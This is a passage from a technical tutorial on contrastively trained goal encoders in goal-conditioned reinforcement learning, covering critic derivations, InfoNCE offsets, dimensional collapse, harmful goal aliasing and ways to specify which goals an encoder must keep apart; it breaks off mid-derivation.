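# Dimensional collapse and goal aliasing in contrastively learned goal encoders

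## Goal encoders, contrastive training and goal aliasing

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains a single agent to reach many different goals. The agent's policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, takes both the current state and the goal as input, so the same agent can push a block or walk to a corner of a maze, depending on the goal. The goal may be a set of coordinates, a sentence or a picture of the desired outcome. Many such agents contain a *goal encoder*, a neural network ψ that turns the goal into a vector, the *goal embedding*. Contrastive training, a common way to train ψ, teaches it to distinguish states that followed an action from states that did not. This method works well, but it can give nearly the same vector to two goals that no user would confuse, and the agent may then competently reach the wrong one.

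A robot arm has to push a block on a table to match a goal image, a photograph that shows the block on either the left or the right. The two possible photographs show opposite goals, but their pixels are almost the same because only the position of a small patch of colour differs. The encoder in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) maps a 64 by 64 pixel image in three colours, or 12,288 numbers, to a vector of 64 numbers. That vector must still encode the block's position for the arm to tell the two goals apart.

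### From trajectories to a critic

The training data need no rewards and no labels. They are trajectories, recordings of the states the arm passed through and the actions it took. The quantity to learn from them is how likely an action is to lead to a given state later on. Its formal version is the *discounted state occupancy*, here in the form that Zheng, Salakhutdinov and Eysenbach (2023), in *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding*, use:

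$$p^{\pi}(g \mid s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-1}\,p^{\pi}_k(g \mid s,a)$$

Here $p^{\pi}_k$ is the probability (for continuous states, the density) of state $g$ exactly $k$ steps after action $a$ in state $s$, when policy π chooses the later actions. The discount γ, a number below 1, gives the near future more weight. One can sample from the discounted distribution by drawing $k$ from a geometric distribution and taking the state $k$ steps later in the recorded trajectory. With γ = 0.99, which Eysenbach and colleagues use, the sampled state is 100 steps ahead on average.

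A *positive pair* joins a state and action with a future state sampled in this way. A *negative pair* joins them with a state drawn from elsewhere in the data. In both cases, the sampled state is the goal. In code, both kinds come from one batch. For example, given 256 state-action pairs and one future state for each, the code scores every state-action pair against every future state. The 256 diagonal entries of the resulting matrix are the positives, and the other 65,280 entries are the negatives.

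The score comes from the *critic*, usually an inner product of two learned vectors, $f(s,a,g)=\phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(g)$. The binary contrastive loss treats each score as a yes-or-no classification, and training maximises

$$\log\sigma\big(f(s,a,g^{+})\big)+\log\big(1-\sigma(f(s,a,g^{-}))\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, $g^{+}$ the positive and $g^{-}$ the negative. The best possible critic follows in two lines. For one fixed triple, the expected objective is $p(g\mid s,a)\log\sigma(f)+p(g)\log(1-\sigma(f))$, where $p(g)$ is how often $g$ turns up in the data overall. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma/(1-\sigma)=p(g\mid s,a)/p(g)$, and therefore

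$$f^{*}(s,a,g)=\log\frac{p(g\mid s,a)}{p(g)}$$

(If all 255 negatives per positive enter with equal weight, the optimum shifts down by log 255 everywhere, which changes no comparison.)

This formula relates the critic to a value function. In reinforcement learning, a value function, or Q-function, is the expected discounted sum of future rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Eysenbach and colleagues define the reward for goal $g$ as the probability that the next state is $g$, scaled by 1 − γ. The discounted sum of these rewards equals the occupancy, so $\exp f^{*}(s,a,g)=Q_g(s,a)/p(g)$. Because $p(g)$ does not depend on the action, the action with the highest score for a given goal also has the highest value.

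Suppose, using invented numbers for the arm, that the "block on the left" state has occupancy 0.30 after a push to the left, 0.03 after a push to the right, and 0.10 across the whole dataset. The optimal scores are then log 3 ≈ 1.10 for the left push and log 0.3 ≈ −1.20 for the right push, so the left push correctly scores higher. The numbers for the right-hand goal are the mirror image.

The batch mixes experience from many commands, so the Q-function belongs to the average policy over commanded goals. It estimates how often the block ends up on the left if the arm keeps behaving as it did across all its tasks, which is lower than if the arm kept pursuing the left. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that acting on this critic still approximately improves the policy, but the proof assumes a finite table of states and actions, an optimal critic and a filter. The filter discards trajectories whose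 probability under the commanded goal differs much from their probability under the goal the agent actually reached. In their ablation the filter sometimes hurt performance, so the main experiments omit it and the guarantee does not cover them. In *ViSA*, Nakamura, Yamanokuchi and colleagues (2026) raise a more practical concern, that the estimate is accurate for often-visited goals but biased for hard-to-reach ones because the positives are states the agent happened to visit.

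### InfoNCE and its free term

The main alternative to the binary loss is *InfoNCE*, which works like a multiple-choice question. Given a state and action, the model must pick the true future state out of $N$ candidates, one positive and $N-1$ negatives. Training maximises

$$\log\frac{e^{f(s,a,g^{+})}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{f(s,a,g_i)}}$$

where the sum includes the positive. There is a good reason to prefer it. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*, compared ten contrastive objectives across five simulated environments and found the binary loss among the least effective, with the InfoNCE variants near the top.

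The loss does not determine the critic uniquely. Adding any number $h(s,a)$ to the scores of all $N$ candidates multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by $e^{h(s,a)}$, which cancels and leaves the loss unchanged. The optimal critic is therefore $\log[p(g\mid s,a)/p(g)]+h(s,a)$ for an arbitrary function $h$ (the papers write this as division by an arbitrary $c(s,a)$). The extra term does not affect comparisons between goals at a fixed state and action, but a policy ranks actions for a fixed goal, and $h$ can change that ranking.

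Suppose training happens to settle on an offset of 3 for the right push and 0 for the left push. For the left-hand goal, the scores become 1.10 for the left push and 1.80 for the right push. For the right-hand goal, they become −1.20 and 4.10. The arm pushes right whichever goal the user gives it, although the loss is perfect and ψ keeps the two goals well apart. When an agent does the same thing under two commands, this kind of offset should be ruled out before the goal embeddings are blamed. An inner-product critic can easily produce such an offset. If all goal embeddings share a component, $\phi(s,a)$ only has to grow along it.

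The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the loss. Eysenbach and colleagues use the square of $\log\sum_i e^{f(s,a,g_i)}$ with a coefficient of 0.01. At an optimal critic, this log-sum is approximately $h(s,a)$ plus the logarithm of the batch size, so the penalty pulls $h$ towards the same constant for all states and actions, which is enough for ranking. Bortkiewicz and colleagues use a coefficient of 0.1 and call the term essential, citing the earlier paper for the finding that InfoNCE deteriorates badly without it.

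They also make the loss symmetric by adding a second multiple-choice question, in which the goal is fixed and the model picks the state-action pair that led to it. An offset that depends on the state and action doesn't cancel in this second question, so in theory the symmetric loss alone would leave only a constant undetermined. They keep the penalty anyway, probably because the policy depends on comparing different actions from the same state, and a random batch seldom contains two of them.

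Zheng and colleagues instead estimate the offset $h(s,a)$ from the data. At the optimum, the average of $e^{f}$ over randomly drawn goals equals $e^{h(s,a)}$, so dividing $e^{f}$ by that average removes the offset. The offset also cancels in their policy loss, which is a softmax over goals.

Other work does not remove the offset. In *PRTS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) build a contrastive critic into a vision-language-action model, a large network that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot movements. They treat the offset as a bias that the network absorbs, leaving the relative temporal information intact. This holds for comparisons between goals but not between actions, though the offset probably does less damage in their pretraining, where the model learns its actions by imitating demonstrations. Nakamura and colleagues include the arbitrary offset in their derivation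 but then set the value function equal to the critic, which preserves the ranking of actions only if the offset does not vary with the action.

### Where the encoder sits

How merging two goals harms the agent depends on which component takes ψ(g) as input. Three arrangements are common, and papers do not always make clear which one they use.

Eysenbach and colleagues and Bortkiewicz and colleagues use ψ **only in the critic**, whose score trains the policy. The policy network receives the raw goal image. If ψ merges left and right, the policy still receives the pixels that distinguish them, but the critic gives each action the same score for both goals, so training on that score does not teach the policy to use those pixels. An additional term in the policy's loss can. When learning from a fixed dataset, Eysenbach and colleagues also train the policy to reproduce the recorded action given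 the goal, and this term does not involve ψ.

The choice of goals for training the policy also matters, and the two groups disagree about it. Eysenbach and colleagues got their best results with random goals from the replay buffer and consistently poor results with future states from the same trajectory. Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that future states worked better in their online setting. If only future states are used as goals, the policy will mostly practise reaching the left-hand goal from states in which the block is sliding left.

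A policy of the form π(a | s, ψ(g)) receives the goal's embedding but never the goal itself. If two goals have the same embedding, the policy cannot distinguish them, and further policy training cannot change this while ψ stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues use a partial version of this arrangement. Their goal embedding and action predictions share one backbone, so the contrastive loss shapes the features used to predict actions, but the action tokens attend to the instruction directly and do not have to go through the goal embedding.

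A designer can also use the encoder in a reward, for instance $r=-\lVert\psi(s')-\psi(g)\rVert$, where $s'$ is the next state, and train the agent with ordinary reinforcement learning. Eysenbach and colleagues list several earlier methods that learn rewards contrastively, often for imitation learning. They stress that their own method learns a value function, which can pick actions directly, while a reward needs a further round of learning. If ψ gives the two photographs the same embedding, a block resting on the right receives full reward under the left-hand goal, and better optimisation doesn't correct this.

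### Collapse and aliasing

Three terms describe what can go wrong inside ψ itself. If we embed a large set of goals and compute the covariance matrix of the resulting vectors, its eigenvalues measure how much the vectors vary along each independent direction.

*Complete collapse* means that all inputs receive the same embedding, so every eigenvalue is zero. It is easy to detect because the critic scores all candidate goals equally and the InfoNCE loss (the negative of the quantity above) stays at chance level, which is log 256 ≈ 5.55 with 256 candidates.

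*Dimensional collapse* means that the embeddings differ but vary along far fewer directions than the space has. A few eigenvalues account for nearly all the variation, and the rest are close to zero. The loss can still fall well below chance level. The collapse is caused by the training dynamics, which are covered in "How goal embeddings lose dimensions during training".

*Goal aliasing* describes particular goals, whereas the two kinds of collapse describe a whole set of goals. Two distinct goals alias when their embeddings are identical or close enough that the critic ranks actions the same way for both. With an inner-product critic, the scores of goals $g_1$ and $g_2$ differ by at most $\lVert\phi(s,a)\rVert\cdot\lVert\psi(g_1)-\psi(g_2)\rVert$, so the rankings match when this bound is small compared with the gaps between the scores of different actions. Aliasing is often desirable. For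 example, two photographs of the block on the left, one taken in the morning and one at dusk, should have the same embedding. *Harmful aliasing* occurs when the two goals call for different actions, so the agent cannot serve both.

It is tempting to treat dimensional collapse as a measure of aliasing. A small example shows why that fails. Let the arm work at four tables, which differ in colour, with the block on the left or the right of each. That makes eight goals, and here are two possible encoders with three-dimensional output:

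| Goal image | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Table 1, block left | (−7, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Table 2, block left | (−5, 0, 0) | (1, −1, −1) |
| Table 3, block left | (−3, 0, 0) | (−1, 1, −1) |
| Table 4, block left | (−1, 0, 0) | (−1, −1, 1) |
| Table 1, block right | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Table 2, block right | (3, 0, 0) | (1, −1, −1) |
| Table 3, block right | (5, 0, 0) | (−1, 1, −1) |
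| Table 4, block right | (7, 0, 0) | (−1, −1, 1) |

A check that only counts dimensions would fail encoder A and pass encoder B. Encoder A has collapsed onto a line, with eigenvalues of 21, 0 and 0, but every goal still has a different vector, and the sign of the first coordinate gives the side on which the block should end up. Encoder B's vectors are spread as evenly as possible, with all three eigenvalues equal to 1, but it is useless to the arm because it encodes the table, which the arm cannot change, and leaves out the block. Every left-hand goal therefore has the same vector as the matching right-hand goal.

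With an inner-product critic, encoder A gives every goal on the same side of zero the same best action, because the score is one number $\phi_1(s,a)$ times the goal's coordinate. This is enough for left and right goals but would fail for a third goal in the middle of the table. That goal's vector might be distinct, but its best action would still match a neighbour's or, at exactly zero, be undefined. A critic based on distance, such as the $-\lVert\phi(s,a)-\psi(g)\rVert$ that Bortkiewicz and colleagues favour, does not have this limitation, since each point on the line can have its own nearest action.

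### The link to goal misgeneralization

*Goal misgeneralization* is the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations unlike those of training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they describe as its first explicit demonstrations. They distinguished it from the more familiar failure in which an agent does nothing sensible in a new situation, since their agent might still avoid obstacles skilfully while heading for the wrong place. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), stress that this can happen even when the designer's specification is correct. Their example on the paper's project site is CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the coin was moved, the agent still ran to the end. Giving the agent the goal as an input, instead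 of leaving it implicit, helps only if the encoder preserves the distinctions the user means. If the block was on the left at table 1 and on the right at table 2 throughout training, Encoder B works perfectly until someone asks for the block on the right at table 1. The arm then competently pushes the block left, because ψ discarded the user's specification before the rest of the agent could use it.

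## Deciding which goals the encoder must keep apart

A useful goal encoder merges some goals, such as morning and dusk photographs of a block in the same position, and keeps others apart. The designer has to specify which goals must stay separate, because the contrastive loss depends on what happened in the data and may merge goals that the user needs to distinguish.

### One policy for two goals

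Merging goals A and B is harmless if one way of behaving is good enough for both. Let $V^{\pi}(s,g)$ be the probability that policy π, starting in state $s$, ends the episode at goal $g$, and let $V^{*}(s,g)$ be the best achievable probability. For a tolerance ε chosen by the user, the test is whether a single policy π, which takes the state as input but not the goal, satisfies

$$V^{\pi}(s,A)\ge V^{*}(s,A)-\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad V^{\pi}(s,B)\ge V^{*}(s,B)-\varepsilon$$

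in every state $s$ where the user might give either command. If the arm can reliably reach both left and right, the best compromise is to choose a side at random, which falls 0.5 short on each goal. Any realistic tolerance therefore makes this merge harmful.

Two merges that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose a push succeeds when the block stops within 2 cm of its target. Targets at 0 and 3 cm can share a vector because a block at 1.5 cm satisfies both. Targets at 3 and 6 cm can also share one because a block at 4.5 cm satisfies both. Merging all three is harmful because no position is within 2 cm of both 0 and 6 cm.

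Ghosh, Gupta and Levine (2018), in *Learning Actionable Representations with Goal-Conditioned Policies*, proposed an earlier test of this kind, in which two goals differ functionally if they require different actions. In their illustration, houses A and B stand close together but on different roads, while C shares B's road. The representation should place B near C and far from A. Their *actionable distance* takes a trained goal-conditioned policy and averages over states how much its action distribution changes with the goal:

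$$D(g_1,g_2)=\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(a|s,g_1)\,\|\,\pi(a|s,g_2))+\mathrm{KL}(\pi(a|s,g_2)\,\|\,\pi(a|s,g_1))\big]$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they diverge. Its average over states can be small even when two goals require different actions in one rarely visited state, so the tolerance test above requires every state to pass. The distance can also be too strict, because Ghosh and colleagues use policies that act more randomly when the choice of action matters less. Two goals therefore count as similar only if they are also equally easy to reach.

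### Goals with the same history

The optimal critic depends on the goal only through the ratio $p(g\mid s,a)/p(g)$. If this ratio is the same for goals A and B at every state and action in the data, their optimal scores are equal, and an encoder with ψ(A) = ψ(B) can achieve the best possible loss. So can an encoder that gives A and B different vectors, if their difference is orthogonal to every φ(s,a). Whether the encoder separates the two goals then depends on the starting weights or some other influence in training, because the loss is the same either way.

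By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals $p(s,a\mid g)/p(s,a)$, so in the recorded data the same states and actions preceded both goals in the same proportions.

If the data covered every action in every state, this indifference would do no damage. The discounted occupancy satisfies

$$p^{\pi}(g\mid s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,p_1(g\mid s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[p^{\pi}(g\mid s',a')\big]$$

where $p_1$ is the probability of reaching $g$ in one step. If A's occupancy is $c$ times B's everywhere, subtracting the last term leaves $p_1(A\mid s,a)=c\,p_1(B\mid s,a)$. One-step probabilities belong to the environment, so every policy then visits A $c$ times as often as B, and the best policy for one is the best for the other. (The argument assumes that the recorded actions depend only on the current state.)

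The ratio reflects only the behaviour recorded in the data. Real datasets leave out many actions, and a better policy may use some of them.

Suppose the block can end up upright or on its side, and that each trajectory consists of one push and the resting position that follows. Hard pushes tumble the block, so it lands upright half the time. A gentle push keeps it upright, but nobody recorded one. The numbers are invented:

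| Push | Share of data | Left, upright | Left, on its side | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard left | 50% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Hard right | 50% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Gentle left | 0% | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Overall p(g) | | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

For both left-hand goals, the ratio is 0.45/0.25 = 1.8 after a hard left push and 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 after a hard right push. Each push in the data produced the two outcomes equally often, so separating them would not lower the loss. But a gentle push, which the data does not include, reaches the upright goal with probability 0.90, compared with 0.45 for the best push in the data. The best shared policy mixes gentle and hard left pushes equally and falls 0.225 short of the best success probability for each goal, so merging the goals is harmful if the tolerated shortfall is smaller than 0.225.

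With a few gentle pushes in the data, separating the goals would lower the loss, but only slightly. Given enough negatives, the most that a distinction can lower the InfoNCE loss is the information it carries about the action. If gentle pushes make up 2% of the data and the hard pushes share the rest equally, separating left from right can lower the loss by about 0.37 nats (the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms). Separating upright from on its side can lower it by a further 0.012 nats, about thirty times less.

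Some goals never occur in the data, such as the block on the right at table 1 in the earlier example. For these goals, $p(g)=0$, the ratio is undefined, and the embedding depends entirely on how the network generalises. Training the policy may not help either. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) describes goal-conditioned datasets in which the current state is enough to predict the right action, so a policy can fit them without using the goal.

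### What a representation must retain

The fullest analysis of which training objectives preserve enough for control concerns representations of the current state. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, call a representation π\*-sufficient if any two states it merges have the same optimal action distribution. It is Q\*-sufficient if they have the same optimal value for every action, a stricter condition that also guarantees that Q-learning on the representation converges to the optimal policy. They assume data that reach every state and action with non-zero probability, and models that fit perfectly. Three objectives then come out differently:

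| Objective | What the representation must predict | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward information | The next state, from the current state and action | Yes, for every reward that depends only on the state |
| State-only information | A later state, from the current state alone | No |
| Inverse information | The action, from the states before and after it | No |

Their counterexample to state-only information has four states and two actions, which the data policy chooses with equal probability. Under this policy, two of the states lead to the same two successors with the same probabilities, so merging them does not worsen the objective. However, to reach the rewarding successor, the agent must take a different action in each of these two states. Planning with the merged state therefore gives a return of 0.5, half the optimal 1.0.

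In the counterexample to inverse information, the representation merges two states where actions remain easy to identify but lead to different rewards, and this halves the return. Requiring the representation to predict the immediate reward does not prevent the merge, since both states can have the same immediate reward.

Rakelly and colleagues then trained image encoders on 50,000 random transitions from a game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. The encoder trained with the inverse objective failed to capture the fruit, which the agent does not control. In a version where the paddle has a gripper that must be open, the state-only encoder retained almost nothing about the gripper, so a decoder predicted the gripper's state at about chance. The forward-information objective worked in both games. When they fitted value functions directly to the optimal values, the average error was roughly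 the same for good and bad encoders, although the resulting policies differed. Small value errors in a few states can change which action ranks highest, so a low average critic error is poor evidence that a merge is harmless.

These results apply to goal encoders only by analogy. Contrastive critics of the form φ(s,a)·ψ(g) resemble the forward objective because they include the action. An encoder trained on video without actions learns $p(g\mid s)/p(g)$ instead. If the gripper opened and closed at random in that video, this ratio can be the same for a goal with the gripper open and a goal with it closed, even though a single action determines which one is reached. The coverage assumption, which the tumbling block violates, matters just as much.

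*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls a goal representation *action-sufficient* if the full goal would add nothing to the choice of action once the state and the representation are known. Let $Z$ be the representation of goal $G$, $S$ the state and $A$ the optimal action. The condition is then that the conditional mutual information $I(A;G\mid S,Z)$ is zero. For a policy that receives only $S$ and $Z$, the average KL divergence between the optimal action distribution and the policy is the sum of this mutual information, which training cannot reduce, and a modelling error, which it can.

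A goal representation that preserves the optimal value can still lose information needed to choose an action. On a line of integers where the agent steps left or right, the distance |s − g| determines the optimal value exactly, but it is 1 for both the goal one step to the left and the goal one step to the right. Hyeon and colleagues observed a similar problem in simulated cube-manipulation tasks, where policies using a value-trained representation succeeded much less often than those using an action-trained one, even with perfect subgoals and a value function that ordered states correctly.

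The counterexample works only if the representation takes both the state and the goal as input. An encoder that receives only the goal cannot merge goals 4 and 6 while preserving values at every state. The two goals are equally far from state 5, but from state 4, goal 4 is zero steps away and goal 6 is two steps away.

Exact sufficiency is also stricter than necessary for a user who can tolerate some error. For agents that set their own subgoals, *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that the goal representation reduces performance by at most a constant times an approximation error. *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) bounds how much the values of two state-goal pairs can differ under a given policy, although similar values do not imply the same actions.

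### Dual goal representations

*Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) describes a goal by its temporal distances from all other states. With a reward of 1 on reaching the goal, the temporal distance is $d^{*}(s,g)=\log_{\gamma}V^{*}(s,g)$, where $V^{*}$ now denotes the optimal discounted value. In a deterministic environment, this is the length of the shortest path. The dual representation of $g$ is the whole function $s\mapsto d^{*}(s,g)$, which is a vector with one entry per state if there are finitely many states.

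Under the sufficiency theorem, there is a policy that acts optimally for every state and goal while receiving the goal only as the optimal distances to it from every state. The policy chooses the action with the highest expected $\gamma^{d^{*}(s',g)}$ over next states $s'$, which is optimal because $\gamma^{d^{*}(s',g)}$ is the optimal value of $s'$. The theorem assumes exact distances and discrete states and actions, the latter of which Park and colleagues call a simplification. In practice, they learn a value function as an inner product of a state vector and a goal vector, and use the goal vector as the representation. The theorem does not cover this approximation.

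A second theorem covers exogenous noise, which is variation in the observation that does not affect goal-reaching. If every observation comes from exactly one underlying state, such as the true position of the block, and the reward depends only on whether the underlying states match, then two photographs of the same state have the same dual representation. This follows because both photographs define the same reward function, so every policy has the same value for both.

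The designer therefore decides what counts as noise when defining the reward. If the reward required observations to match exactly, the exact dual representation would merge no goals, since every goal is at distance zero from itself and at least one step from any other. The practical recipe uses an exact-match reward, so its resistance to noise presumably comes from how the network generalises. When Park and colleagues added random noise to the goals at evaluation in three environments, the learned representation held up better than raw goals.

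For the tumbling block, optimal distances have an advantage over contrastive ratios because they do not depend on how often anyone pushed gently, as long as the data include some gentle pushes. The best chance of success from the start is then 0.90 for the upright goal and 0.45 for the other. With γ = 0.99, the distances are about 11 and 80, since a low chance of success counts as extra steps. If the data include no gentle pushes, a value learner has no relevant examples to learn from either.

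It is less clear how much an agent gains from exact distances. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) compared exact distances in simulated mazes with learned representations and with random codes, one per maze cell. For a four-legged robot in a large maze, success was 30.0% with exact distances, 32.2% with learned representations and 31.9% with random codes, differences well within the noise. The agents apparently used little beyond the goal's identity, so in this setting keeping goals distinct mattered more than arranging them by distance. Because every cell had a different random code, the experiment did not test harmful merging of goals. It also covers only navigation from state coordinates.

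### Writing down the required distinctions

A designer can make the test checkable by listing *matched goal pairs*, which are pairs of goals that differ in only one attribute.

1. List the attributes that vary between the goals users may command, including incidental ones such as lighting.
2. For each attribute, write a pair that differs in that attribute alone. For a graded attribute such as position, include the widest gap the user would accept as the same goal and the narrowest that they would not.
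3. Apply the one-policy test with the tolerance written as a number, and mark the pair "keep apart" or "may merge".
4. Repeat each "keep apart" pair in every context, here at all four tables, including combinations that never occurred in training.
5. Check that the data contain actions that make one goal of the pair more likely than the other. One way is to train a classifier on equal numbers of examples to tell, from a state and action alone, which of the two goals followed. If a capable classifier stays at chance, the contrastive loss has no signal for that pair and the remedy is new data.

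For the block, with success within 2 cm, the list might begin as follows:

| Matched goal pair | Does one policy serve both? | Verdict | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, block left or right | No | Keep apart | Pushes in both directions at table 1 |
| Block on the left, upright or on its side | No | Keep apart | Gentle and hard pushes |
| Block positions 6 cm apart | No | Keep apart | Pushes of different lengths |
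| Block positions 3 cm apart | Yes, by aiming between them | May merge | None |
| Block left, at table 1 or table 2 | Yes, by pushing left at whichever table is present | May merge | None |
| Block left, in the morning or at dusk | Yes | May merge | None |
| Block left, arm parked left or right | Only if the user ignores the arm | User decides | Varied parking positions, if it matters |

The last row needs an explicit decision because the contrastive loss treats the whole photograph as the goal. The arm's final position depends largely on its actions, so it carries a lot of information about them. The loss therefore rewards ψ for encoding that position, even if the user cares only about the block.

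## How goal embeddings lose dimensions during training

Even if the data contain enough signal to separate every goal pair on the designer's list, training can produce an encoder whose embeddings vary along too few directions. Negative pairs do not prevent this, because an encoder can reach a low loss using very few dimensions.

Complete collapse leaves the InfoNCE loss at chance level (5.55 with 256 candidates), so any encoder that scores positives above negatives does better. But two dimensions are enough to bring the loss close to zero. If 256 goal vectors lie at equal intervals on a circle of radius 141, and each state-action pair has the same vector as its own goal, then each positive scores about 20,000 and its two closest negatives score about 6 less. The loss is then about 0.005. In a 64-dimensional embedding, the other 62 dimensions could reduce the loss by at most that amount.

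Restricting the length of the embeddings adds some pressure to spread them across more dimensions. Many contrastive methods scale each embedding to length 1 and divide the scores by a constant called the temperature. With a temperature of 0.07, the same circle gives a loss of about 3.3, so using more dimensions would lower the loss. The experiments below show that encoders of this kind still lose dimensions.

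Once the embeddings stop using a direction, the loss also does little to restore it. The gradient of an inner-product critic on each φ is a weighted sum of goal vectors, and the gradient on each ψ is a weighted sum of state-action vectors. If neither set of vectors has a component along some direction, neither gradient does. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) describes the contrastive loss's resistance to collapse as self-limiting for a related reason. As the embeddings become more alike, the pull of the positive and the push of the negatives increasingly cancel.

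### The SimCLR experiment

Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) showed in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* that dimensional collapse can occur even in methods that train with negatives, which might be expected to prevent it. Until then, researchers had mainly reported it in methods that train without negatives. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR, a contrastive method for images, on the ImageNet photo collection for 100 epochs. SimCLR makes two distorted versions of each image, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours. These two versions form a positive pair, and the other images in the batch supply the negatives.

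Jing and colleagues then embedded the validation images as 128-dimensional vectors and computed the singular values of the vectors' covariance matrix (these equal its eigenvalues, because the matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues). Several of the singular values had dropped to nearly zero.

The embeddings in this test came from the *projector*, a small network that SimCLR places between the image encoder and the loss. When Jing and colleagues removed the projector, the encoder's own 2,048-dimensional output collapsed too, and the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on that output fell from 66.5% to 51.5%. The layer next to the loss therefore seems to be the most prone to collapse. In contrastive reinforcement learning, that layer is usually ψ(g), so a policy that takes ψ(g) as input may receive a goal embedding that has lost dimensions.

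### Features that vary within positive pairs

To explain the collapse, Jing and colleagues analysed an encoder simple enough to solve, a single matrix $W$ that maps an input $x$ to the embedding $Wx$. The two members of a positive pair are $x_i$ and $x'_i$, where $x'_i$ is $x_i$ plus noise. The score is minus half the squared distance between embeddings, and training is plain gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Applying the chain rule to the InfoNCE loss gives

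$$\frac{dW}{dt}=WX,\qquad X=\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_{ij}(x_i-x_j)(x_i-x_j)^{\top}-\sum_i(1-\alpha_{ii})(x'_i-x_i)(x'_i-x_i)^{\top}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the probability that the model currently assigns to candidate $j$ when the correct answer is $i$. The first sum is a weighted covariance of the differences between samples, and the second is a weighted covariance of the differences within positive pairs.

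If $X$ stays fixed, the solution is $W(t)=W(0)\,e^{Xt}$. Along an eigenvector of $X$ with eigenvalue λ, training multiplies the weights by $e^{\lambda t}$. They grow if the input varies more between samples than within positive pairs. If it varies more within pairs, they shrink towards zero and the embedding loses that direction. In a simulation with a 16 by 16 weight matrix, Jing and colleagues added noise to eight of the sixteen input dimensions, and singular values of $W$ vanished once the noise was strong enough.

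For a goal encoder, the positive is a future state, so time plays the part of the distortion. A feature that changes a lot between the current state and the goal varies strongly within positive pairs. Take two independent features with the following invented covariances, and hold $X$ fixed:

| | Between samples | Within positive pairs | Growth rate λ | Weight after time 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1, changes slowly | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | multiplied by e⁴ ≈ 54.6 |
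| Feature 2, changes fast | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 | multiplied by e⁻² ≈ 0.135 |

If the two weights started equal, the weight on feature 1 is now about 400 times the weight on feature 2. Variance grows with the square of the weight, so the embedding is effectively one-dimensional. The encoder maps two goals that differ only in feature 2 to nearly the same vector.

This extends the theory that Jing and colleagues developed for noisy copies of the same input, and it probably overstates the danger. Suppose a feature has the same distribution now and later, and all samples carry equal weight. If its future value is completely unpredictable, it varies exactly as much within pairs as between them, so its weight does not change. Covariances of 0.5 between samples and 0.9 within pairs require a correlation of −0.8 between present and future, as with an arm that tends to swing to the opposite side. The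 weights $\alpha_{ij}$ emphasize negatives close to the current sample, which reduces the covariance between samples and makes shrinkage somewhat easier. That effect fades as the feature's weight shrinks, so an unpredictable feature should disappear gradually, without the exponential decay in the table.

The theory also assumes that one encoder processes both members of a pair. Many goal-conditioned critics train two, φ and ψ, as Eysenbach and colleagues did in 2022 and *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) does. The difference matters for feature 2. For two linear encoders with small starting weights and an inner-product critic, a similar calculation gives a growth rate equal to the absolute value of the covariance between the feature's present and future values. In the example, the covariances are 0.4 for feature 1 and −0.2 for feature 2, so both weights would grow, feature 1's twice as fast.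 Feature 2's weight can grow because φ and ψ can together represent the rule that an arm on the left now will be on the right later, whereas a shared encoder that measures distance cannot. With two encoders, the features at risk are those whose future value cannot be predicted from the current state and action.

Both versions predict that the encoder keeps slow-moving objects. If a block stays in one place for most of a trajectory but in different places across trajectories, its position varies little within positive pairs and a lot between samples. Within-pair variation therefore doesn't explain why some agents match the arm's position and ignore the object, as described in "When an aliased goal sends the agent to the wrong target".

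### Slow growth in networks with several layers

An encoder can also be slow to learn a small object because the object contributes little variance to the image. If a block covers only a few pixels, the features that encode it grow at a positive but low rate. A network with more than one layer widens the gap between these features and faster-growing ones.

Jing and colleagues studied this in a two-layer linear network, $W=W_2W_1$, with noise weak enough that every eigenvalue of $X$ is positive. A single layer would then keep all its dimensions. With two layers, the gradient on each matrix contains the other:

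$$\frac{dW_1}{dt}=W_2^{\top}W_2W_1X,\qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt}=W_2W_1XW_1^{\top}$$

They proved that the two matrices gradually align, so that each output direction of the first layer feeds a single input direction of the second. (The proof requires that no two singular values of a matrix end up equal.) After that, each pair of matching singular values, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, evolves separately:

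$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt}=\sigma_1\sigma_2^2\,(v^{\top}Xv),\qquad \frac{d\sigma_2}{dt}=\sigma_2\sigma_1^2\,(v^{\top}Xv)$$

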